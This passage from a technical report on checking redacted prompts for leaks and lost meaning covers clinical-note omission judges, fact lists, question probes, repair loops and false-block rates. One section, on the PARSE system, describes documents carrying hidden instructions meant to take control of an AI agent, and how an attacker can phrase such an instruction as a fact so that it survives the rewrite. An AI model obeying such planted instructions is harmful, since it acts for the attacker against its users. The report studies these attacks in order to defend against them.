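These results suggest that a visible placeholder will be easier for a verifier to check than a silent deletion. If the redacted prompt contains "take [MEDICINE_1] daily", the placeholder shows that a medicine's name is missing, and the verifier can check whether the advice depends on the medicine. If the redactor deletes the phrase, the message still seems complete. This is an inference, because Fu and colleagues did not test redacted prompts.

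Markers that help the verifier may not help the destination model, which cannot give advice about a medicine identified only as [MEDICINE_1]. The redactor could therefore produce two copies, one with markers for the verifier and one without them for sending. The leak checks would still have to run on the copy that is sent.

If the redactor leaves no placeholders, an ordinary program can still compare the original prompt with the redacted one and insert a marker for the verifier wherever words have disappeared. This works well for deletions and small edits. If a language model has rewritten the whole prompt, nearly every word differs, so the verifier has to compare facts instead of words.

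### Clinical notes with one fact removed

The most thorough test of checking fact by fact comes from medicine. AI scribes turn recordings of consultations into clinical notes, and a second model, called a judge, often checks the note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes to test whether these judges notice omissions, and reported the results in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and one of the judges they tested is their own.

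Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact from the transcript, and in the other 202 it has an added or altered statement. Doctors' notes could not serve as the clean versions because all 98 notes in an audit had at least one significant discrepancy with the transcript. The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and used the list to repair the notes.

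Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information, and 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. The other attempts usually failed because some of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

Fox and colleagues then tested eight designs for a judge, which cover every combination of three choices:

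- The judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also that the note is complete.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- The system asks it once, or asks eight times and combines the answers.

The table shows how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin, counting a tie as half, for four of the eight designs tested on the 495 evaluation pairs. A judge that guessed would score 0.50.

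| Design | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, one answer | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, one answer | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support only, score, eight answers | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness, score, eight answers | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Across all eight designs, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Explicitly asking about completeness helped only a little.

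In practice, a judge has no complete version of the same note to compare against, so it must assess each note on its own. The last design in the table flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A yes-or-no version flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete ones. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and automatically searching for a better prompt did not produce a usable detector at these settings.

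These results come from one family of GPT models. A Gemini model tested with two of the designs scored 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions and over 0.95 on added or altered content. It did better on single notes, where one design caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The detection rate therefore depends on the model, but Gemini still scored much lower on omissions than on added or altered content.

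People may not have the same particular difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors reviewed messages drafted by AI for omissions and factual errors, and caught only between a quarter and a third of each.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

The remedy is to replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with a closed question about each fact. Fox and colleagues tested this in two forms. The longer form is a pipeline:

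1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. An audit removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The shorter form does the listing and checking in a single call to one model. Its prompt came from GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The prompt worked only when the model could reason at length. The model scores the note out of 10, and the system flags any note that scores below 10.

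| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judge designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods are a clear improvement, but the better one still misses nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. They catch more when the missing fact is critical, at 39.7% and 58.9% of those cases. The pipeline also identifies the missing fact, which a redactor would need to fix the omission, while the single prompt gives only a number.

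The list by itself accounts for only part of the improvement. On a held-out set of 151 pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. When it received the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score, it reached 0.634. Giving a separate verdict on each item in a similar list raised this to 0.786. Extra reasoning also helped the ordinary judge, but with both the list and extra reasoning it reached only 0.699.

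The system must also avoid averaging the verdicts, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. When Fox and colleagues set a threshold on this average, it caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

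That rule depends on judging well which facts are critical. Extending it to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0% but flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. A simpler method that used about 62 unaudited facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no sensible note includes every small fact a patient mentions.

One objection to these results is that the researchers built the test by listing facts, which favors methods that do the same. They reply that the simpler method, with its own prompts and fact list, ranked omissions about as well as the pipeline, but that method also lists facts and so shares the advantage. They also gave a doctor ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed. The doctor agreed with the pipeline every time without knowing which method had produced each verdict, but was also a co-author of the paper.

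The advantage is smaller on real notes, which are a better test. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of those with a verified omission but also 44.2% of those in which reviewers found no fault. Real notes leave out more than the artificial ones, so the old threshold was far too strict. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, compared with 29.9% at 9.8% for an ordinary judge. The pipeline, which the researchers did not readjust, caught 51.7% at a false-alarm rate of 22.4%.

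A fact list is also a poor way to find additions, because a note can include every fact on the list and still contain invented statements. When the researchers ranked notes by the share of facts present, the pipeline scored 0.661 on added or altered content, worse than all eight ordinary designs. A verifier that uses a fact list needs another check for invented details.

### The weak point of a fact list

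As with the list of private values, the verifier checks only for what is on the list. Writing a complete list is harder for a model than judging the items on one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared the two in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on a task with a known set of right answers. As the models grew, their scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging given items and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing the whole set.

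A verifier's job is easier than that because the original prompt contains all the facts. The extraction method used by Fox and colleagues recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed for a set of invented consultations. That count somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because it covers only the 27 of 30 fact lists that passed the models' review. Still, it suggests that listing facts from a text is much more reliable than listing answers from memory.

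Asking a second model to review the list may not fill its gaps. The reviewer can judge and remove a wrong entry, but it may overlook a missing one because the list contains nothing to flag it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports that lists become less complete when reviews only remove items. A review should therefore include a second reading of the original prompt, specifically to add what the list lacks.

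### How redacted prompts differ from clinical notes

Omissions should be easier to find in redacted prompts than in clinical notes. A clinical note condenses a long conversation and rightly leaves out much of it. A redacted prompt starts as a copy of the original and should keep most of its facts, so a missing fact is more suspicious. The verifier also has less text to check and can compare the two versions word by word.

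Other differences make the job harder. A scribe has no reason to turn "67" into "in their sixties", but a redactor does this on purpose. A list for a redacted prompt should therefore state each fact only as precisely as the answer requires. For the stent patient, it could be:

- The user is over 60.
- The user had a stent fitted within the past few months.
- The user takes aspirin daily.
- The user wants advice on exercise after the procedure.

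The hospital is not on the list because the advice does not depend on it. Writing such a list requires judging what a good answer would use, which is harder than listing everything in a transcript.

Repeated facts also matter differently in a prompt than in a clinical note. Both methods that Fox and colleagues recommend failed when a fact was missing from its main place in a note but appeared in full elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4. With those notes left out, the pipeline caught 30.5% of omissions and the single prompt 44.1%. Such an omission matters in a clinical note because a doctor may look only at the section on medicines. A destination model reads the whole prompt, so one remaining mention is enough, and a verifier that approves the prompt has not misjudged its meaning. But if the repeated fact is a private value, one remaining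 mention is a leak.

In the earlier example, a company redacts 1,000 prompts a day, and 950 of them are fit to send. If the clinical rates carried over, the pipeline would wrongly block about 26 of those 950 a day, and the single prompt about 59. If the other 50 had all lost a fact, the pipeline would catch about 12 of them and the single prompt about 18. The rates changed a lot between artificial and real notes, so a company should expect them to change again for prompts.

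### Fact lists for rewritten documents

*PARSE* (Pai, 2026) applies the same technique to documents that an AI agent retrieves from outside, which can contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent. PARSE rewrites risky documents to neutralise these instructions, but rewriting can also destroy facts. In one example, a plain paraphrase of a company's annual report replaced the exact sales figures with "substantial revenue growth", so an agent that had to calculate the growth rate could no longer do so.

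To avoid losing facts in a rewrite, a model first extracts a list of facts from the document. Another model rewrites the document with instructions to keep them all, and a consistency checker then looks for each fact in the result. If any are missing, the system rewrites the document once more with an instruction that names them. The same loop would suit a redactor, because a failed check leads directly to a repair.

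The evidence that the checker works is thin. Of 122 tasks based on real documents, the agent completed 91.8% with the originals, 86.9% with PARSE and 82.8% with plain paraphrasing, so PARSE's advantage over paraphrasing was five tasks. Only 50 of the documents went through the full process, and the model that rewrote them was stronger than the one used for plain paraphrasing. Pai did not test the system without its checker, and no record remains of how often the checker found a missing fact.

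Pai also describes a weakness that would matter more in redaction. If an attacker phrases an instruction as a fact, the extractor may put it on the list, and the system will then preserve it. A private value could survive in the same way. Suppose the stent patient's fact list includes "The user was treated at XX Hospital". The redactor removes the hospital, the checker reports a missing fact, and the repair puts the hospital back. Every fact on the list must therefore be in a form that is allowed to leave the trust boundary.

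### Question probes

Instead of checking whether a fact is present, a verifier can test whether a reader can still answer questions about the task. Hu and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. A model writes questions about the task from the original prompt. The questions should not ask for private values.
2. A model answers them from the original prompt, which gives the reference answers.
3. The same model, with the same settings, answers them from the redacted prompt alone.
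4. The system scores how well each pair of answers agrees.
5. The average of these scores is the usefulness of the redacted prompt.

Answers with a fixed form, such as numbers, score 1 or 0, with some tolerance for small differences. For open questions, a judge model receives the question and the two answers but neither prompt. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, 0.25 for "Cannot determine", and 0 for a wrong or contradictory one.

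The table applies the rules for open questions to four earlier versions of the stent patient's message: the reasonable one ("in my sixties", "a few months ago"), the same text with the aspirin detail reversed, the same text without the stent, and the almost empty "I would like advice on exercise."

| Question | Reference answer | Reasonable | Aspirin reversed | Stent missing | Almost empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
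| What procedure did the user have? | A stent | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| How long ago was it? | Three months | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Which medicine does the user take daily? | Aspirin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| How old is the user? | 67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0.56** | **0.25** |

Only the reasonable version passes at a threshold of 0.7, which Hu and colleagues use for exact answers. It passes narrowly because it loses a whole point for vagueness that doesn't make general exercise advice worse.

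The verifier could ask better questions, such as "Is the user over 60?" and "Did the procedure take place within the past year?" The reasonable version would then score 1.00, but the version with the aspirin reversed would rise to 0.75 and the version without the stent to 0.81, so both would pass. This is the same averaging problem as with clinical notes, and it gets worse as the number of questions grows. A safer rule is to require a full score on every question that the answer depends on.

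The scores are at least consistent between models. Hu and colleagues had two models answer questions about 100 prompts at four levels of redaction, and the resulting usefulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.958. But a later test showed that two models can agree on a score that does not measure usefulness.

### A usefulness score that came from the leak

Hu and colleagues first reported that, over 400 prompts, their system reduced the share of probes that recovered a private value from 45.7% to 30.4%, while usefulness stayed near 0.97. Usefulness was also about 0.97 on the separate set of 160 test prompts, but a text search found that almost all of those redacted prompts still contained private values. After the final scrub, usefulness fell to 0.000 on all 160.

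A model could answer these questions only because of the leak. Suppose a redactor changes "I am 67" to "I am in my sixties" but misses a later mention of 67. A model asked for the user's age will find the number and get full marks, but it will get no marks for the same question once the scrub removes that mention.

The redacted versions of the 160 prompts had scored slightly higher for usefulness than the originals, which scored 0.917. This was a hint that something was wrong, because redaction cannot add information about the task. Part of the increase may come from selection, since the system keeps only edits whose measured usefulness is high enough.

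That selection also kept some leaks in place, because the system rejects any edit that pushes usefulness below the threshold, and removing a private value lowers the score if that value is the right answer to a question. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining leakage to this. When they switched the usefulness test off in a trial with 30 prompts, the final score was only 0.111. They take this as proof that the test prevents excessive redaction. It probably does, but some of the lost usefulness may have depended on leaked values.

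The scoring gave credit only for exact values or numbers close to them, so the result of 0.000 does not mean that the scrubbed prompts were worthless. When the researchers carefully generalised every private value, usefulness was still only 0.033. Random substitutes scored 0.075, because a false age was sometimes close enough to the true one to earn a point. A score that ranks a false age above a true age range is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Adding rules for ranges of money, dates and durations raised the score for generalisation to 0.276, and the judge that compared whole prompts gave it 0.431.

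This was also the worst-case test set, in which every quasi-identifier mattered to the task. Questions about the task were therefore usually about private values too, and the rule against asking for private values could not separate the two. No redactor can score well on such a test, because it must remove the values needed to answer the questions.

Most real prompts are probably milder, like the stent patient's, which includes a private detail that isn't needed for the advice. In the researchers' milder set of 120 prompts, generalisation averaged 0.415 for exact answers. This average covers only 76 prompts, because the other 44 had no exact value to ask about. Banking prompts averaged 0.567 and medical prompts 0.167, though only 18 prompts were medical.

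A verifier can avoid the false result by running its question probes after the scrub, on the exact text it will send. A program can also compare each reference answer with the list of private values and reject any question whose answer is on it. The model can then write a less precise question about the same fact, such as whether the user is over 60. This won't help if the user wants a target heart rate, because calculating it requires the exact age.

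## Turning the verdicts into send, repair or stop

The verifier produces one result for leaks and one for meaning, and the system has to turn them into a single decision. Hu and colleagues let a redacted prompt go only if it meets both of these conditions:

*L*₊ ≤ 0.05 and *U* ≥ *τ*

Here *L*₊ is the top of the 95% range for the leak probes' hit rate, *U* is the usefulness score, and *τ* is the lowest acceptable usefulness score. The threshold *τ* is set at 0.7 when the score depends on exact answers and at 0.5 when a judge marks the whole prompt.

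### Why one blended score is not enough

The PromptGraph formula showed how a blended score can hide a loss of meaning, and it can hide leaks just as easily. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR-Bench*, tested AI agents that hold a user's private documents and talk to an outside model that presses them for details. The privacy score is the share of protected details that the agent withheld. The utility score is the share of the details needed for the task that it handed over. The overall score is

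*λ* × privacy + (1 − *λ*) × utility

with *λ* set to 0.5.

| Agent | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 75 | 86 |
| Apertus 70B | 58 | 82 | 70 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 48 | 82 | 65 |

A cut-off of 70 would accept Apertus, although it leaked 42% of the protected details. A larger *λ* penalises leaks more, but it also favours agents that don't answer. At *λ* = 0.9, an agent that never answered would score 90, because it would withhold everything.

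Two separate verdicts also show what kind of repair a prompt needs:

| Leak check | Meaning check | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Send |
| Fail | Pass | Hide more |
| Pass | Fail | Restore some detail |
| Fail | Fail | Restore enough detail to make the prompt useful, then hide private values one at a time |

### The repair loop

The last row follows the loop that Hu and colleagues designed. An earlier version corrected both faults in the same round and could go back and forth forever, hiding a date because it leaked and restoring it because the answer needed it. The new version works in a fixed order:

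1. **Reach the usefulness threshold.** If the redacted prompt is too vague, the redactor restores detail until *U* reaches *τ*. It gives up on this step after two attempts in a row that bring no improvement.
2. **Hide one value further.** The system picks the value that contributes most to the measured leakage, and the redactor makes only that value vaguer or removes it. The verifier then runs both checks again.
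3. **Keep the change or undo it.** The change stays if *U* is still at least *τ*. Otherwise the system undoes it and tries once to gain some usefulness by restoring detail. If that fails, it sets the value aside as one it cannot hide and moves on to the next.
4. **Stop.** The loop ends when the prompt passes both checks or after 3*n* + 5 rounds, where *n* is the number of private values. With five values, the limit is 20 rounds.

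The system sends the prompt only if its results also stay steady over three rounds. If the loop fails, a person gets a report listing the values it could not hide and the questions that exposed them. Those values are private, so the report has to stay inside the trust boundary.

Suppose the list for the stent patient's message contains the age, the hospital and the date of the procedure. The loop removes the hospital, changes "67" to "in my sixties" and changes "three months ago" to "a few months ago". The prompt remains useful after each change, and it passes. But if the extractor has also listed the stent, hiding it leaves a request for advice after an unnamed procedure. This makes the prompt less useful, so the system undoes the change. The probes then keep finding the stent, and the prompt can never pass. The list should therefore distinguish values that must never be sent from facts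 that may be sent once nobody can tie them to a person.

Even when the system puts usefulness first, a prompt must still meet the leak threshold before it is sent. But this priority keeps some private values in the text, and measured leakage still averaged 30.4% across the 400 prompts when the loop ended. When Hu and colleagues switched off the leak check in a trial with 30 other prompts, leakage in the final texts was 32.7%, only slightly higher. This rough comparison suggests that the leak check helped more by blocking prompts (250 of the 400) than by improving them.

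The rule that usefulness never falls below the threshold also applies only to the measured score. Language models vary in their answers, so a prompt that scores just above *τ* may really be just below it.

### The order of the final chain

A prompt that passes the loop is still not ready to send, as the audit that found literal private values in almost every final text showed. Hu and colleagues now require a longer chain:

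1. The loop generalises private values wherever a vaguer version still serves the request.
2. An ordinary program scrubs every remaining literal copy of a listed value.
3. The system measures usefulness again on the scrubbed text.
4. Stronger models try to recover private values from that exact text.
5. The system sends the prompt or refers it to a person.

The scrub runs after the loop because it can only delete, and placeholders scored much lower than generalisation in the comparison of whole prompts. Scrubbing first would be simpler and just as safe for the listed values, but it would delete "67" before the loop could change it to "in my sixties".

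The scrub follows the loop to catch anything the rewriting missed or put back. The re-test comes last because it covers what the scrub cannot, such as values missing from the list and facts a reader could infer from a combination of details. If the stronger models run outside the trust boundary, the re-test itself discloses the prompt. Any prompt edited after the re-test should go back to the second step, since nobody has checked the new wording.

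### How false blocks add up

Stricter thresholds catch more leaks but also stop more clean prompts. Suppose a company redacts 1,000 prompts and 100 of them still leak. Suppose also that the verifier catches 80% of the leaking prompts and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It would stop 80 leaking prompts and 90 clean ones, and let 20 leaking prompts through.

The check is useful because it cuts the share of sent prompts that leak from 10% to 2.4%. But more than half of its 170 alarms are false. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need nearly six hours to review them all.

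As the redactor improves, a larger share of the verifier's alarms are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts leak, the same verifier stops 8 of them and 99 clean ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. Staff may conclude that the verifier has got worse, although its error rates have not changed.

A second check can catch some of the remaining leaks, but it makes its own mistakes. The table adds a second leak check to the earlier case with 100 leaks. Both checks have the same error rates, and their mistakes are independent.

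| Rule | Leaking prompts stopped | Leaking prompts sent | Clean prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Two checks, stop if either flags the prompt | 96 | 4 | 171 |
| Two checks, stop only if both flag it | 64 | 36 | 9 |

Under the stricter rule, the second check stops 16 more leaks and 81 more clean prompts, or about five false blocks for each extra leak stopped. Two checks that use the same model probably share many mistakes, so the second would catch fewer new leaks and add fewer false blocks than this. A check on meaning also adds false blocks, because a clean prompt has to pass it too.

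These figures are less serious when a flagged prompt can go back to the redactor for repair instead of being stopped. But repairing a clean prompt removes detail needlessly, and the repaired prompt may then fail the check on meaning.

### Measured false-block rates

The best measurements come from related tasks. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested a system that screens developers' prompts before they reach an AI coding assistant. A language model reads a company policy written in plain language, then allows the prompt, blocks it or marks it for review. The test prompts were synthetic and unredacted, so the model had no original to compare them with. With the best model, the system stopped 355 of the 368 prompts with forbidden content and wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless ones.

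Park and colleagues gave the same policy to four models:

| Model | Forbidden prompts stopped | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

Llama did worst on both counts, so a verifier that raises more false alarms does not necessarily catch more leaks. With the best model's rates, the hypothetical company would stop about 97 of its 100 leaks and 27 clean prompts. Those rates are probably too optimistic for redacted prompts, where the remaining clues are often subtler than a password or a "confidential" marker.

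Of the 17 falsely blocked prompts, seven asked about security procedures, such as how to replace the keys that give programs access to a service, but contained no key. Five contained test data that looked real but was clearly labelled as test data. Three contained Korean words that sound like confidentiality markers, and two contained harmless cautions such as "don't commit".

The test data matters most for redaction, because a redactor that replaces real values with invented ones constantly produces realistic false data. A verifier that sees only the redacted prompt may mistake an invented account number for a real one, but a verifier with the original can check whether the number is on the private list.

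PolicyGuard also blocks a prompt when the model takes more than ten seconds, the network fails or the program cannot read the model's answer. This is the right default for privacy, but it turns technical faults into false blocks. In the main test, 93 of the 927 answers were not in the required format. A program that accepted looser formatting recovered their verdicts. Without it, the rule would have blocked about a tenth of all prompts because of formatting alone.

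Suleymanov and colleagues found that vague instructions led judges to flag harmless paraphrases of the user's own question. A verifier given vague instructions might flag the stent patient's request for exercise advice merely because the original prompt also asks for it.

A general-purpose judge can block far more than 3%. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) covers another related task, checking the safety of debates between AI agents. There, a general-purpose judge blocked between 17% and 54% of harmless debates, depending on the subject, while a specialised guard blocked at most 5%. On programming problems, the judge's false blocks lowered the agents' accuracy by 24.4 percentage points.

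### Prompts that cannot be both private and useful

Some stops are not mistakes, because some answers depend on the very details that must stay private. Hu and colleagues turn their limit on useful information into a criterion for such cases. No acceptable version exists if

*u* > *ℓ* + *I*(*X*; *T* | *S*)

*u* is the amount of information about the task that the redacted prompt must carry, and *ℓ* is the amount it is allowed to reveal about the private values. The last term has the same meaning as in the earlier formula. The request is impossible if it needs more information than the permitted leakage and all the useful non-private information combined.

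In the request for a target heart rate, the answer depends on exact age. If 64 ages are equally likely, the age holds 6 bits of information. Nothing else in the prompt affects the result, so the last term is zero. If the prompt is allowed to reveal only 3 bits about the age, it can narrow the 64 ages down to a group of eight, so the heart-rate formula cannot give one exact answer.

The criterion explains such failures, but it is hard to use as a test because nobody can measure these quantities for an ordinary prompt, and a 5% hit rate is not a number of bits. A failed loop also doesn't prove that a prompt had no version both private and useful, since the redactor may have done a poor job or the verifier may have wrongly flagged a good version. Hu and colleagues describe the 250 prompts that their loop refused as early warnings, but they do not count how many had an acceptable version that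 the system missed or rejected. A company could estimate how many of its own stops were avoidable by asking staff to rewrite a sample of the stopped prompts and counting those they can make both private and useful.

The share of prompts that a system can send automatically depends heavily on how many private details the answers need. In the 160 test prompts where every quasi-identifier mattered to the answer, the full chain released none, because usefulness was zero after the scrub. In another set of 120 prompts, where about 40% of the quasi-identifiers mattered, 81 prompts (67.5%) met both thresholds after generalisation.

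Half marks from the judge were enough to meet the threshold. The published averages and release rates together imply how many of the released prompts had full marks:

| Subject | Released, out of 30 | Full marks | Half marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 30 (100%) | 26 | 4 |
| Legal | 21 (70%) | 17 | 4 |
| Travel | 16 (53%) | 5 | 11 |
| Medical | 14 (47%) | 8 | 6 |

Of the 81 released prompts, 25 scored only 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would block them and reduce the release rate to 46.7%. The change would hardly affect banking prompts, but only 5 of the 30 travel prompts would still be sent.

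The contrast between 0% and 67.5% also exaggerates the effect of the milder prompts, because the two figures use different measures of usefulness. The 0% is based on questions with exact answers, and by that measure 24.2% of the milder set was released. The 67.5% also comes from a fixed set of rules for generalising values, not from the repair loop, whose pass rate fell sharply once the verifier's questions were made plainer. With placeholders and the same thresholds, 58.3% of the milder set would have been released, 11 fewer prompts than with the fixed rules.

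A company can use these results to sort its prompts roughly in advance. When the subject of the question is itself private, a person will often have to decide whether to send, repair or stop the prompt.

### Better instructions for the repair

Even if a good version exists, a redactor told only to "remove private information" may not find it. In their e-mail study, Cai and colleagues gave the model that rewrote the drafts a contract, a structured set of rules that a program builds from the user's request and the first draft. It specifies:

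- what to keep, such as the purpose of the e-mail, the current status and the next step
- what to make vaguer, including details that would let the recipient work out a private fact
- what not to add, such as new names, dates, amounts or promises
- what form the e-mail should take, such as a status update or a list
- what could stand in for a private detail, such as a range instead of an exact figure.

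If two rules conflict, privacy takes priority. Another rule, meant to prevent excessive redaction, is that a detail is not sensitive merely because the e-mail is about health, law or money. The detail can stay if the task needs it and it reveals nothing private.

A local model rewrites the draft under the contract, and PrivacyChecker, from *Privacy in Action* (2025), then inspects the result. It lists each flow of information in the message, including who would receive the information, and judges whether each flow is appropriate. If it rejects the draft, the local model revises it using the checker's comments. After three failed rounds, the system blocks the e-mail.

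The comparison system used the same checker but sent rejected drafts back to the agent that wrote them. Both systems handled the same 149 tasks, with and without pressure for exact details.

| Result | Checker only | Contract, local rewrite and checker |
|---|---|---|
| E-mails with a leak, ordinary requests | 11.41% | 4.03% |
| E-mails with a leak, under pressure | 28.19% | 18.79% |
| Usable e-mails, ordinary requests | 85.2% | 92.6% |
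| E-mails that fully did the task, ordinary requests | 43.0% | 39.6% |

"Usable" includes e-mails that did only part of the task, and the whole improvement came from these. The rewritten e-mails were useless less often but also complete slightly less often, as one would expect when vaguer details replace exact ones.

The checker contributed little to the drop in leaks. For ordinary requests, it rejected none of the rewritten drafts, and 6 of the final e-mails leaked, compared with 8 when drafts were rewritten under the contract without a checker. This difference must come from variation between runs, since the checker sent nothing back. Under pressure, it rejected only a handful of drafts, and 28 e-mails leaked, compared with 32 without it.

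The contract made a clearer difference. Cai and colleagues had the local model rewrite the same set of drafts under different instructions. With a general instruction to protect privacy, leaks remained in 11 of the ordinary e-mails and 48 of those written under pressure. With the full contract, leaks remained in 7 and 22. If a company's verifier keeps returning the same prompts, improving the redactor's instructions may therefore help more than adding a second verifier.

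The leak rates come from an evaluator that uses the same model as the checker. The model that judged usefulness is from the same DeepSeek family, and the only human review was informal spot checks.

Zheng and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker separately and scored the results without a judge model. Adding it to three agents raised their privacy scores by 6 to 28 points and changed their utility scores by less than 3 points. The agents still disclosed between 24% and 43% of the protected details, and the scoring could not detect paraphrased ones.

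### When no version passes

A privacy check cannot safely fall back on the original prompt when redaction fails, as some other prompt-editing software does when its edits fail. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects typing errors and unclear wording before a small local model answers. It rejects any edit that moves too far from the original, and if it rejects them all, the model gets the original prompt. This is sensible when the worst outcome is a typing error, but a developer who copied this default for a privacy check would send the unredacted versions of the prompts that were hardest to redact.

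If a rewrite loses more than 30% of the technical terms, *LLM-Redactor* goes back only one step, to the earlier version with placeholders. This happened to 16.5% of the prompts that identified someone through context and to 1.4% of those with ordinary personal details. The placeholder version lacks the rewording that was supposed to hide the context, so it needs its own leak check before it is sent.

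If no redacted version is acceptable, the system has three main options:

| Fallback | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt | Nothing leaves the trust boundary | The user gets no answer and may paste the original into a chatbot |
| Answer locally | Nothing leaves, and the user gets an answer | The answer may be worse |
| Ask the user | The user may know which details matter and which are safe to share | The user may approve a leak |

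Answering locally works best when the question is private but easy. For example, a small model can calculate the target heart rate by applying the formula to the exact age. The user's machine could also get the formula from the destination model and fill in the age locally.

*LLM-Redactor* gives some idea of how many prompts a local model might handle. Before any redaction, a local model with three billion parameters sorts prompts into simple ones, which it answers itself, and complex ones. It answered 94% of the prompts with ordinary personal details, 75% of configuration files with passwords and similar secrets, 54% of the prompts that identified someone through context, and 38% of those with company code. But the prompts came from simple templates, and the figures do not measure the quality of the local answers. Prompts that fail a verifier are also likely to be harder than average.

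Asking the user has the advantage of prompting them to think about privacy, which many people don't do otherwise. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people did tasks with a chatbot. Without a privacy panel, eight showed no sign of considering privacy, and none did anything to protect private details. In a study of a similar panel, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that it had made them think more about privacy or become more careful. These were short studies, and what people say afterwards may not match what they do a month later, after many false alarms.

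A warning should suggest a specific change to the prompt. *Disclose with Care* (2026) compared ways for people to edit their answers after an interview with a chatbot. Those who received suggested edits from an AI left in far fewer personal details than those who edited freely, although both groups felt about equally comfortable with the result. A user's comfort is therefore poor evidence that a prompt is safe.

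A useful warning would also point to the words that caused it. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a collection of nearly 250,000 real queries in which an AI system marked the phrases that revealed something private and explained what they revealed. The researchers used the collection to train small models that could one day warn people on their own devices. The work is preliminary and does not show how people would respond to the warnings.

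For the stent patient, a good warning might say that the prompt still contains the hospital's name and offer a version without it. If the patient wants a target heart rate, the warning could explain that the calculation needs their exact age and offer to run it locally. The patient may also choose to share their age. A nurse asking about a patient may not have the right to make that choice, so the system should send such cases to someone who does, or keep them inside the trust boundary.

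## Choosing the verifier, where it runs and what it costs

The verifier has to run inside the trust boundary because it compares the meaning of the redacted prompt with that of the original, which must stay there. This usually means running it on weaker hardware than the destination model uses. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) points out that a dental school may not be able to afford the memory and processors that a large model needs. A hospital group or bank with its own servers can run a much larger open-weight model (one that anyone can download).

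Part of the leak check could run elsewhere, because the model that plays the outside reader needs only the redacted prompt. The list of private values has to stay inside, and so does the step that compares the reader's answers with the list.

Running a model locally does not by itself keep a prompt private. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines popular programs for running models on a personal computer, such as LM Studio and Ollama. It cites internet scans that found local model servers open to the public, and argues that running a model locally does not settle what the software does with a prompt after receiving it. A verifier adds to this risk because it creates more records. Hu and colleagues recommend encrypting their system's logs, setting an expiry date for them and restricting which network addresses the machine can contact, because the failure reports and logs can contain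 the values that the redactor removed. The text being checked may also contain instructions, so the system should present every prompt to the verifier as material to inspect and never as commands to follow.

### How much weaker local models are

On unredacted prompts, the local model of Hu and colleagues recovered 49% of the private values, against 67% for a stronger outside model. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for travel prompts to about 20 for banking and legal ones. They also compared two local models on 60 other prompts. The table sets those results beside the outside model's score from a separate test on 160 prompts:

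| Model | Where it runs | Private values recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5-35B | Locally | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Locally | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | Outside | 77.9% |

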